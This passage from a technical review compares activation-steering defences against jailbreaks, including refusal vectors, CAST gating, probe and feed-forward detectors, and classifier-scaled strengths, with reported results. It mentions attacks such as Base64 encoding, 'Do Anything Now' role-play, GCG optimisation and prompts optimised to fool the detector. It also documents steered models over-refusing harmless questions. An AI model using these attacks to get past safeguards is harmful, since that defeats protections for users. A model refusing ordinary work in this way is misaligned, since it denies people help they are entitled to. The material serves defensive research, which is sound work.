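If the true length is 3 and the noise variance is 160, the average has length 5 with 10 examples and about 3.2 with 160 examples. A multiplier of 2 then gives a push of length 10 with 10 examples and 6.3 with 160. Some of the higher multipliers that Bas and Novak found safe may therefore have produced pushes about as long as those from lower multipliers with fewer examples, although a larger share of each push would have been in the intended direction.

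### What the plain refusal vector costs

Sheng and colleagues give the clearest measurement of what a strong fixed vector does. To test their learned method, they also ran each model with the plain refusal vector added on every prompt. They built this vector from 720 harmful requests by subtracting the mean last-token activation for requests the model answered from the mean for an equal number it refused. The table gives each percentage without steering and then with it.

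| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate, average of seven attacks | 49 → 100 | 21 → 100 | 25 → 99 |
| XSTest compliance | 92.4 → 4.0 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 82.0 → 6.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50 → 10.4 | 50 → 4.5 | 50 → 3.5 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 81 → 65 | 96 → 1 | 79 → 0 |
| MATH accuracy | 45 → 37 | 67 → 2 | 44 → 0 |

The vector stopped nearly every attack in all three models, but none of them would be usable with it. Llama's main problem was over-refusal. The model answered only 4% of the harmless XSTest questions in full, and in one published example it declined to summarise the plot of the TV series *Breaking Bad*. It still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems.

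The theory in the previous section may explain the difference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the vector adds 5 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt, where log-odds of zero mean an even chance of refusal.

| Prompt | Log-odds before | Chance of refusal before | Log-odds after | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | −1 | 27% | 4 | 98% |
| Harmless question that sounds harmful | −3 | 5% | 2 | 88% |
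| Arithmetic problem | −7 | 0.1% | −2 | 12% |

The same steering strength affects prompts very differently because they start at different distances from a refusal. Harmless questions that sound harmful start closest to the jailbreaks, so the model starts refusing them before other harmless prompts as α rises.

Steering damaged Qwen differently. It still complied with 71.6% of the XSTest questions, but it solved only 1% of the GSM8K problems. The XSTest judge counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer was inaccurate, so the 71.6% may include poor answers. In one example, a user asks how to play kickball, and the steered model declines, then rambles about a nonexistent confusion in the question. A developer who looked only at XSTest would have underestimated the damage.

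The defence success rates may also count some nonsensical replies as successes, because the judge could label each response only as a rejection or a jailbreak. In one example, an attacker gives Llama a harmful request in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and the steered model replies in Base64 that decodes to gibberish. Llama's defence success rate against this type of attack was 100%, so if the example came from the test set, the judge counted the gibberish as a rejection. The unsteered model's reply was also gibberish.

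The perfect scores also apply only to jailbreaks written without knowledge of the steering. In a separate test, Sheng and colleagues optimised prompts against the steered Llama for 200 steps using GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for wording that jailbreaks the model. The defence success rate was 79.5%, compared with 57.5% for the unsteered model under the same attack.

All of these figures come from strong steering, so they show the damage done by blocking nearly every attack. As Sheng and colleagues increased α, the strength of the plain vector, refusals of jailbreaks rose and performance on ordinary tasks fell. A weaker setting would therefore do less damage but let more attacks through.

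### A milder result

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a much better trade-off with a different vector. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They mainly study a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to match its activations on a jailbreak to the original model's activations on the plain request behind it. Training matches the activations at the last few tokens before the reply, usually about six tokens of the chat template.

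Shah and colleagues computed a steering vector by running the fine-tuned and original models on the same jailbreaks, averaging the differences between their activations at those tokens, and scaling the result to length 1. They added the vector to the original Qwen3-8B at its later layers and tested the steered model on held-out jailbreaks and benign prompts.

| α | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts refused |
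|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 20.7% |

The refusal rate for jailbreaks rises along an S-shaped curve, and the rate for benign prompts begins to rise at a higher α. Between the two rises, steering stops many attacks and causes few false refusals. Shah and colleagues treat α = 10 as the best setting because it is the largest value before the model starts to degenerate. This criterion is only the first of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' two steps. If false refusals were limited to 5%, the best of these four values would instead be α = 5, which blocks 61% of the jailbreaks. The best value under that limit may well lie between 5 and 10, where there are no results.

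The right limit on refusals of harmless requests depends on how rare jailbreaks are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak and the rates in the table apply to all traffic. Among a million prompts, α = 10 would stop all 1,000 jailbreaks and refuse about 207,000 harmless requests. α = 5 would stop about 612 jailbreaks and, at the measured rate, refuse no harmless requests. But the confidence interval for that zero extends to 3.8%, or about 38,000 requests, so the test was too small to show that α = 5 would refuse acceptably few.

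The method of counting refusals also affects the results. Shah and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a standard phrase such as "I cannot", and they checked a sample of the other responses by hand. By this count, the unsteered model refused about 1% of the jailbreaks. But a separate judge that checked for harmful content classified only 62.6% of the attacks on the same model as successful. Many responses neither opened with a refusal nor provided the harmful content, so at low α the refusal rate understates how often attacks fail.

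The confidence intervals also imply that the results at α = 10 include about 82 prompts of each kind, compared with 98 at the lower strengths. The last row of the table therefore doesn't cover exactly the same prompts as the other rows.

Qwen3-8B gave the most favourable results of the five models that Shah and colleagues tried. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same method blocked 99.0% of the jailbreaks at α = 20 but also made the model refuse 56.1% of the benign prompts. Phi-4-reasoning refused 72.4% of the jailbreaks and 35.7% of the benign prompts at α = 10, and a moderate share of its responses to benign prompts were empty. At the same α, Gemma-4-E4B refused 33.7% of the jailbreaks and 5.1% of the benign prompts, and it became unstable at α = 50 and above. GPT-OSS-20B needed α = 400 to refuse about half of the jailbreaks, and its responses to benign prompts were then too degraded to use.

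The paper attributes these different values of α to differences between models in the length of the vector, but its formula scales every vector to length 1. If the vectors did have length 1, the values probably differ because the activations differ in length, and the remedy would be to report strength relative to that length.

### Why the two vectors behave so differently

When the vector blocked every jailbreak, Llama failed to answer 96% of the harmless XSTest questions in full, while Qwen3-8B refused about 21% of its benign prompts. One plausible reason for the gap is the way each team built its vector. Sheng and colleagues compare requests that the model refused with different requests that it answered. The two groups can also differ in topic, wording and length, and any average difference of this kind becomes part of the vector:

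v = (effect of refusing) + (average difference between the two groups of requests)

Shah and colleagues instead compare two models' activations on the same prompts. Subtracting one set from the other largely cancels the content of the prompts and leaves mainly what the fine-tuning changed. The fine-tuning data also included 100 benign prompts on which the model learned to keep its original activations. This may have favoured changes that affect jailbreaks more than ordinary requests.

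The training recipe can't be the whole explanation, since it produced 21% false refusals in one Qwen3 model and 56% in another. The tests also differ in ways that probably favour Shah and colleagues. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound harmful, whereas Shah and colleagues do not name their benign prompts. If those prompts are everyday instructions, like the ones in their training data, the model is less likely to refuse them to begin with and should still answer them under stronger steering. Their jailbreaks are also less varied. They built their vector from harmful requests rewritten by another language model and tested it on new requests disguised in a similar way, while Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, including ciphers and optimised strings of tokens.

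A fair comparison would add both vectors to the same model, raise α until each blocks the same share of the same jailbreaks, and then count refusals on the same harmless prompts. Without this test, we can't attribute the difference between 96% and 21% to the vectors alone.

Shah and colleagues' vector also requires a fine-tuned copy of the model, a drawback that the sweep doesn't measure. A developer with such a copy could deploy it instead. No held-out jailbreaks succeeded against the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, though its MMLU score fell from 80.3% to 75.0%. The vector's advantage is that the developer can adjust its strength, or turn it off, without retraining the model.

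### Three early attempts to reduce the cost

In 2024, three groups tried to make refusal steering less damaging while keeping the strength fixed. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still build on their ideas or compare newer methods with theirs.

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed only a small share of the numbers in each activation. They found a safety direction by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most. They then kept the largest entries of that vector by absolute value and set the rest to zero, so keeping two entries of (3, 0.2, −4, 0.1) gives (3, 0, −4, 0). They reported that changing about 5% of the entries, or about 205 in an activation of 4,096 numbers, worked as well as changing all of them.

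Changing fewer entries doesn't necessarily mean weaker steering. In the example, the full vector has a length of 5.005 and the shortened one 5. But if a vector's length is spread evenly over its entries, keeping 5% of them cuts the length by more than three-quarters, and the shortened vector may do less damage simply because it is weaker. To show that the choice of entries helps, an experiment has to compare full and shortened vectors that block the same share of jailbreaks.

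Sheng and colleagues later tested Jailbreak Antidote on their three models. Each cell in this table gives the percentage without steering, then with Jailbreak Antidote, then with the plain refusal vector.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate | 49 / 77 / 100 | 21 / 47 / 100 | 25 / 30 / 99 |
| XSTest compliance | 92.4 / 84.8 / 4.0 | 97.2 / 89.2 / 71.6 | 82.0 / 70.8 / 6.0 |
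| GSM8K accuracy | 81 / 81 / 65 | 96 / 78 / 1 | 79 / 68 / 0 |

The paper reports an average of 43.94% for Jailbreak Antidote on Gemma, but its figures for the seven attacks average 29.9%. If 29.9% is correct, the method improved Gemma's defense against jailbreaks by about 5 percentage points and lowered its XSTest compliance and GSM8K accuracy by 11 points each. The results were much better on Llama, where defense against jailbreaks improved by 28 points, XSTest compliance fell by about 8, and GSM8K accuracy did not fall.

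The averages also don't show some large reversals, in which steering appears to have made attacks more effective. Qwen's success rate against one family of attacks, which includes the Base64 prompts, fell from 71% to 5%, and Gemma's against GCG fell from 75% to 1%. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, and they depend on the strength Sheng and colleagues chose for Jailbreak Antidote, so they are weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

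Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, changed the model instead of the vector. They trained the steered model to match the original, unsteered model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. They call the method KL-then-steer because the training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. They then deployed the trained model with the steering vector. The model learns to compensate for steering on harmless prompts. The training includes no harmful prompts, so it doesn't directly teach the model to compensate on those, but the vector may still lose some of its effect there.

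The best version prevented only 44% of the jailbreak attacks that worked on the original Llama-2-chat-7B, though its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, was only slightly lower than the original's. The method also requires changing the model's weights, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of steering.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a more precise direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large collection:

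h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is the fixed direction of a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in the activation, which is zero for most features. O'Brien and colleagues identified features connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and clamped them, which means holding f at a chosen value c whatever the prompt. If d has length 1, clamping one feature is the same as steering along d with a strength of:

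α = c − f

The setting c is fixed, but the push, c − f, is smaller when more of the feature is already present. Suppose c = 10. A plainly harmful request with f = 7 receives a push of 3, a jailbreak with f = 1 receives 9, and a harmless question with f = 0 receives 10. Clamping therefore avoids overshooting on requests the model was already likely to refuse, but pushes harmless prompts at least as hard as jailbreaks.

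Clamping made Phi-3 Mini more resistant to jailbreaks, including attacks spread over several turns, but lowered its scores on general benchmarks. It also did worse on safe prompts with no apparent connection to refusal.

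## Steering only the prompts that look harmful

Most prompts don't need a push towards refusal. Gated steering adds the vector only when a detector flags the prompt as harmful:

h ← h + g × αv

Here g is 1 for a flagged prompt and 0 for any other. The developer must now choose both the detector's threshold, which determines which prompts receive the vector, and α, which determines how strongly the vector steers them.

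### How CAST decides when to steer

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which later papers often use as a baseline. CAST uses a condition vector, c, to detect harmful prompts and a refusal vector, v, to steer them.

To build the condition vectors, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred the averages and took their first principal component as that layer's condition vector.

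When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation onto c and calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and the projection. The calculation simplifies to:

s = |h · c| / (‖h‖ × ‖c‖)

If c = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a score of 3/5 = 0.6. The activation (−3, 4) points the other way along c but also scores 0.6. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to the projection, which barely changes small numbers. Harmful prompts can score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the model and layer.

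A grid search therefore chooses three things: the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The results don't carry over between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048. In Zephyr, a version of Mistral, it was to steer when the score at layer 2 exceeded 0.558.

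Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector from different data, combining 100 harmless Alpaca instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an agreement. For example, they contrasted "Explain dark matter. Sorry I can't" with "Explain dark matter. Sure! Let me". They recorded activations only on the opening words of the response. The instruction is the same in both versions, so the vector should mostly represent refusing rather than the topics that models refuse to discuss. They chose α by hand, with values from 1.1 for Zephyr to 26 for Danube 3, a small model from the company H2O.

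CAST checks the condition only once, while the model first processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the refusal vector at every token that follows. If it doesn't, CAST never adds the vector, even if the reply turns harmful.

InferAligner, an earlier gated method by Wang and colleagues (2024), takes its steering vector from a different, safety-trained model. Zhao and colleagues use both methods as baselines for their own method, which computes a steering strength for each prompt.

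### Results on plain requests

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts refused without steering, then with the refusal vector applied to every prompt, then with the gate.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |
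| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |

The gate removed nearly all of the over-refusal. In six of the seven models, it also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 to 16 percentage points, partly because the detector missed some of those prompts. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The gate brought several weakly protected models close to that level, including NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals.

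This was an easy test for a detector, because none of the harmful prompts was a jailbreak and the harmless prompts, which were tasks such as listing world religions, hardly resembled the harmful ones. The scoring was also loose. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any listed word or phrase, such as "sorry", "illegal" or "harmful", so a reply that answered a dangerous request and added a warning would count as a refusal.

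### Why a small misfire rate matters

When harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts that a gate steers can be harmless. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and that a gate steers 95% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. It steers 95 harmful prompts and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the prompts it steers are harmless. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 95% of the steered prompts would be harmless.

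The F1 score hides this problem when the developer calculates it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as Lee and colleagues did. The gate in the example has an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced set but 0.48 on the 10,000 prompts. A developer should therefore choose the threshold using a mix of prompts that resembles real traffic.

The choice of α affects only the 293 prompts that the gate steers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of refusal start at −1 for the harmful prompts and −4 for the harmless prompts that trigger the gate, and that each unit of α raises them by 1.

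| α | Refused, of 95 harmful prompts | Refused, of 198 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 4 |
| 3 | 84 | 53 |
| 5 | 93 | 145 |
| 7 | 95 | 189 |

Raising α from 3 to 5 makes the model refuse 9 more harmful prompts and 92 more harmless ones. α has no effect on the model's response to the five harmful prompts that the gate missed or the 9,702 harmless prompts that it correctly left alone. Without the gate, α = 5 would steer those 9,702 prompts too, and the model would refuse about 1,160 of them if they started at −7.

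The gate therefore limits both the harm and the benefit of a high α. Once the model refuses nearly every flagged harmful prompt, only a better detector can stop more attacks.

### Prompts in disguise

The main weakness of a gate like CAST's is that it is fitted to plain harmful requests, so it can miss the same requests when a jailbreak disguises them. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) report an extreme case in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They built a detector for RWKV-6, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The detector flagged every plain harmful prompt, but none after they wrapped the prompts in the "Do Anything Now" role-play.

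Disguises can also cause detectors to flag harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan found that detectors trained only on plain prompts often reacted to the jailbreak template instead of the request inside it. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, such a detector flagged 100% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template. It would stop many jailbreaks, but also users who paste an ordinary question into an elaborate role-play.

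The remedy was to add hard negatives, examples that look harmful but aren't, to the training data. Bosco and Srinivasan used harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak templates. In Falcon-Mamba, another model without attention, this reduced the share of wrapped harmless prompts that the detector flagged from 0.78 to 0.00. The remedy worked in every model except Zamba2, which combines attention with Falcon-Mamba's design. At one of the two places they tested in Zamba2, the detector still flagged all the wrapped harmless prompts.

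Bosco and Srinivasan's detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries that a logistic function turns into a probability of harm. The probe is applied to a layer's output before it is added to the residual stream. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the gate steers the whole reply. They avoided checking each token separately because the tokens after a flagged prompt also tend to look harmful and would keep triggering the gate.

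The results on Falcon-Mamba separate the work of the gate from the work of the vector. All figures are percentages.

| | No steering | Vector on every prompt | Vector behind the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that dictate how the reply begins: success | 98.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Role-play attacks: success | 81.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Fictional framing: success | 87.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Harmless questions refused | 12.0 | 86.0 | 12.0 |

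Attack success is the same with and without the gate, so the defence comes from the vector and its strength. The gate explains the difference in over-refusal. However, the harmless test questions came from the kind of data used to train the detector. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of the harder harmless questions from OR-Bench.

Attackers can also target the detector. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimised a prompt against the detector and the steering together, attack success rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. The same kind of attack failed against steering that was always on. On Falcon-Mamba, however, the detector still flagged all 100 optimised prompts.

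### Reading the feed-forward output

In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) argue that the residual stream is a poor place to look for harm because it mixes contributions from every earlier layer and token. They read the output of one feed-forward block instead. On one common interpretation, a feed-forward block compares its input with patterns stored in its weights and adds information associated with those that match. A disguised request should therefore still match patterns related to its harmful subject.

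Luo and colleagues average the block's output over all the tokens of a prompt, subtract the mean of the training data and keep 96 principal components. They then compare the result with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt, and steer if:

(cosine similarity to the harmful average) − (cosine similarity to the harmless average) ≥ θ

The training set has 505 prompts of each kind, so after centring, the two averages are exact opposites. A prompt's similarity to one average is therefore always the negative of its similarity to the other, and the gate steers the prompt if twice its similarity to the harmful average reaches θ. The chosen values of θ lie between −0.04 and 0.03, so the gate steers almost any prompt on the harmful side of the centre. Like CAST, this gate compares each prompt with a single direction, but it keeps the sign of the similarity and reads a different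 part of the model.

It also learns from plain requests, taken from AdvBench and Alpaca, but Luo and colleagues tested it on five kinds of jailbreak, including requests disguised as code or logical formulas. The cells list percentages for the unsteered model, CAST and the feed-forward gate, in that order.

| | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate | 66.4 / 97.6 / 97.8 | 44.0 / 98.6 / 97.4 | 44.0 / 92.2 / 98.0 |
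| XSTest compliance | 90.0 / 78.8 / 86.0 | 97.2 / 95.6 / 96.4 | 95.2 / 93.6 / 94.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 87.5 / 64.5 / 83.0 | 90.5 / 66.0 / 86.0 | 95.0 / 86.0 / 91.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.7 | 84.7 / 24.7 / 84.3 | 91.3 / 87.0 / 91.3 |

Here CAST blocked most jailbreaks although it was trained on plain requests, so a gate trained this way can catch disguised requests too. Bosco and Srinivasan, however, got far worse results with their version of CAST. The feed-forward gate's main advantage is that it misfires less often.

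The misfires can be concentrated in one kind of prompt. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CAST lowered Gemma's accuracy on 300 maths problems by 60 points. They used deterministic decoding, so a problem that CAST didn't steer should get the same answer as before, and CAST must therefore have steered at least 180 of the problems. Their paper opens with an example in which CAST leads a model to refuse a question about how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie target. Lee and colleagues' tests on everyday instructions didn't reveal this problem, since CAST raised refusals there by at most 6.6 points. A developer should measure misfires on each kind of task that users bring.

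The feed-forward gate also misfires sometimes. AlpacaEval win rates fell by 4 to 4.5 points in all three models, and XSTest compliance fell by 4 points in Phi-4-mini. The XSTest judge counted partial refusals as compliance.

If steering is rarely applied to harmless prompts, a developer can use a higher α. Luo and colleagues varied α from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B and found that scores on harmless tasks barely changed. An attack that encrypts the request inside code failed at α = 0.5, but stopping the attack based on logical formulas required an α of at least 1. They set α to 2, partly as a margin against attacks they hadn't tested.

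### Choosing among several strengths

A gate can have more than two settings. The defence in *TRYLOCK* (Thornton, 2026) uses a separate classifier with 3 billion parameters to label each prompt as safe, suspicious or an attack, and sets α to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 accordingly. Thornton first fine-tuned the steered model, a version of Mistral 7B, to prefer refusals over harmful answers.

A test of fixed strengths on this model, with 249 attacks and 50 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, produced an unexpected result.

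| α | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8% | 44% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 26% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 100% |

At α = 1, steering towards refusal made the model refuse less on both harmful and harmless prompts. This can't happen in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, where the total probability of refusal words never falls as α rises. Thornton hypothesizes that weak steering may disrupt the refusals learned in fine-tuning without being strong enough to replace them. A rise of almost 20 points over 249 attacks is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one model and one vector. This is reason enough to test low strengths rather than assume they are harmless.

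Thornton advises against any α between 0.5 and 1.5. The classifier's two lower settings are at the ends of that range, and the test of fixed strengths included neither.

When the classifier chose α, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, the same as with α fixed at 2, while refusals of harmless prompts fell from 60% to 48%, a difference of six prompts out of 50. The classifier was weak, even though its training data included jailbreaks. It labelled 18% of attacks as safe, including 7% of direct attacks, 25% of attacks spread over several turns and 29% of encoded attacks. It also labelled 10 of the 50 harmless prompts as attacks. To counter encoded attacks, Thornton converted disguised text to a standard form before the model read it, which reduced attack success from 8.0% to 5.6%.

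### Why not just block the prompt?

If a detector can identify harmful prompts, a developer could return a fixed refusal whenever it flags one, without needing a steering vector or α. A fixed refusal also avoids two problems that steered replies can have, which are turning into nonsense and starting as a refusal but then giving the harmful answer. In Bosco and Srinivasan's role-play test, 169 of 200 steered replies opened with a disclaimer, but 28 of the 200 clearly went back to helping.

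Bosco and Srinivasan compared fixed refusals with steering, using the same detector for both. Each reduced attack success from 100% to 0%. On the harder OR-Bench questions, the model refused 32.5% without a defence, 47.5% with fixed refusals and 46.3% with steering. They conclude that steering added no protection of its own, and they present their gate as a way to study refusal, not as the best defence to deploy.

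The best argument for steering over a fixed refusal is that the model can still answer some harmless prompts that the detector flags by mistake. In the earlier example, a fixed refusal would block all 95 flagged harmful prompts and all 198 flagged harmless ones. Steering at α = 3 would block 84 of the harmful prompts and 53 of the harmless ones, so the model would answer 145 more harmless prompts but also 11 more harmful ones. The detector picks out suspicious prompts, and the model's own tendency to refuse helps separate the harmful ones from the harmless.

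This advantage can be small. In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, steering at the one strength that worked made the model refuse 94% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that the detector had flagged. A lower α gave too little protection, and a higher one made the text incoherent. The reply therefore holds only if some strength makes the model refuse most flagged attacks but still answer many flagged harmless prompts, and they found none in that test.

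Thornton's results are more favourable to steering. With the classifier but no steering, 24.1% of attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded and 46% of harmless prompts were refused. Adding steering reduced attack success to 8.0% and raised refusals of harmless prompts only to 48%. Blocking every prompt labelled suspicious or an attack would have caught 204 of the 249 attacks, but it would also have refused at least 32 of the 50 harmless prompts. Using three steering strengths allowed a milder response to uncertain cases. This advantage would probably shrink with a better classifier, since fewer prompts would be uncertain.

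For simple refusals with an accurate detector, blocking is the better choice. The case for steering is stronger when the detector's results are often uncertain, or when the developer wants something other than a refusal. For example, steering can make a model more likely to answer a category of prompts, which blocking can't do. Lee and colleagues did this by using a condition vector to find the prompts and then subtracting the refusal vector.

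## Setting the strength from where a prompt lies

A gate like CAST's applies the same α to every prompt the detector flags, however close the prompt already was to refusal. Position-based methods can instead steer a jailbreak more strongly the farther it lies from refusal.

### The smallest sufficient push

Suppose that a score measures how close an activation h is to producing a refusal, and that the model refuses once the score reaches a target, τ. The simplest kind of score is the dot product w · h, which multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of a fixed vector w and adds up the results. Adding αv to h raises this score by α × (w · v), so the smallest α that reaches the target is:

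α = max(0, (τ − w · h) / (w · v))

The max sets α to zero for an activation that has already passed the target. The formula requires w · v to be positive, since otherwise adding v doesn't raise the score. If both vectors have length 1, w · v is the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the push has to be twice as long as a push along w. The shortest push that reaches the target is along w, which is a reason to use the same direction for scoring and steering.

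In this invented example, w and v are the same vector of length 1, and τ = 1.

| | Score before | Score after fixed α = 3 | Smallest sufficient α | Score after that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | −4 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Jailbreak B | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless question | −3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The fixed push is too weak for Jailbreak A and stronger than Jailbreak B needs. The formula brings both exactly to the target. It also brings the harmless question to the target, so the model refuses a question it would have answered under the fixed push.

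The formula makes this mistake because a low score shows only that the model is about to answer, which is wrong for a jailbreak but not for a harmless question. A developer could choose a w that measures harm, so that harmless prompts already score past the target. The formula would then not steer them, and its success would depend mainly on how well w separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

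### Uses outside jailbreak defence

Several groups have developed versions of this approach for other problems. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) treat steering as a problem in control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system within set limits. For each layer, they train a probe that predicts an attribute of the output, such as its toxicity, from the activation. As the model generates each token, they adjust the activation only if it falls outside an allowed range, moving it the shortest distance that brings it inside.

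The range can be specified as a probability. For example, requiring a logistic probe to give at least a 75% probability of positive sentiment means setting τ to ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on toxicity, sentiment and the choice between English and Spanish. They prove that the steered activation ends up inside the range, but acknowledge that the same guarantee for the generated text requires much stricter assumptions.

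Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use the smallest push to reduce wrong answers on tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as multiple-choice questions. Their probe estimates the model's error, so they steer the score down to a threshold instead of up:

push = ((τ − w · h) / ‖w‖²) × w if w · h > τ, and zero otherwise

They write α for the threshold, which is τ here. Their paper also gives a shorter formula, max(0, (τ − w · h) / ‖w‖²), but it gives zero exactly when steering is needed, so implementations should use the formula above.

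The threshold still needs tuning. Hedström and colleagues try K values of τ on N calibration examples and accept a value only if it raises accuracy by more than:

√(ln(2K / δ) / (2N))

δ limits the chance of accepting a threshold that doesn't really help, and they set it to 0.01. With 10 candidate values, accuracy has to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points on 1,000 examples, or more than 19.5 points on 100 examples. If no value passes, they don't steer the model.

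They suggest harmlessness as a future use of the method. The performance measure would then have to include false refusals, because a threshold that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score if tested only on jailbreaks.

### Letting a classifier scale the push

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, set a separate strength for each token:

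α = (maximum strength) × (probability that the activation comes from undesired text)

A logistic classifier at each layer estimates the probability. If the maximum strength is 3, activations with log-odds of −4, 0 and 4 receive an α of about 0.05, 1.5 and 2.95. The smallest push that would reach the target keeps growing as an activation moves further away, but this strength levels off at the maximum. This cap limits the damage to the text, though it may leave an extreme activation short of the target.

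The classifier learns to tell undesired text from a control set of text that steering should leave alone. The steering vector instead comes from comparing undesired text with examples of the desired behaviour. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues explain that the control set should be separate from these examples when the desired behaviour is narrow, such as refusal. Most harmless text looks nothing like a refusal, so if the control set contained only refusals, nearly all other text would be steered. The harmless question in the earlier example, for instance, lies far from refusal but needs no steering.

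Their main test was on toxic text. They trained on 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones and 32 controls, and steered the output of the attention blocks. For each method, they chose the setting that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by more than 5% or lowering MMLU scores by more than 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the steered model's output as a percentage.

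| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means, fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Hedström method, smallest sufficient push | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| Difference of means, scaled by the classifier | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Scaling by the classifier reduced toxicity further in all three models, with similar drawbacks. The smallest sufficient push did about as well as a fixed strength. However, the developers of a competing method made this comparison, and Hedström and colleagues designed their method to correct errors, not to reduce toxicity.

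A smaller demonstration used refusals as the desired behaviour and bananas as a stand-in for a forbidden topic. When the strength varied up to a maximum of 2, the model continued a story unrelated to bananas much as it would have without steering. A fixed strength of 1 turned the story into computer code or other irrelevant text. For a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the published continuations replace the bananas with numbers, cheese or other fruit, and none is a refusal. Steering can therefore keep a model off a topic without making it decline the request, so a jailbreak defence needs a separate test of whether the model refuses.

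*Dr. No* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to make them abstain from unanswerable questions. It calculates the strength from a few sparse autoencoder features associated with abstaining. The strength rises most steeply midway between the typical feature values for abstaining and for answering. An optional minimum strength steers every input at least slightly.

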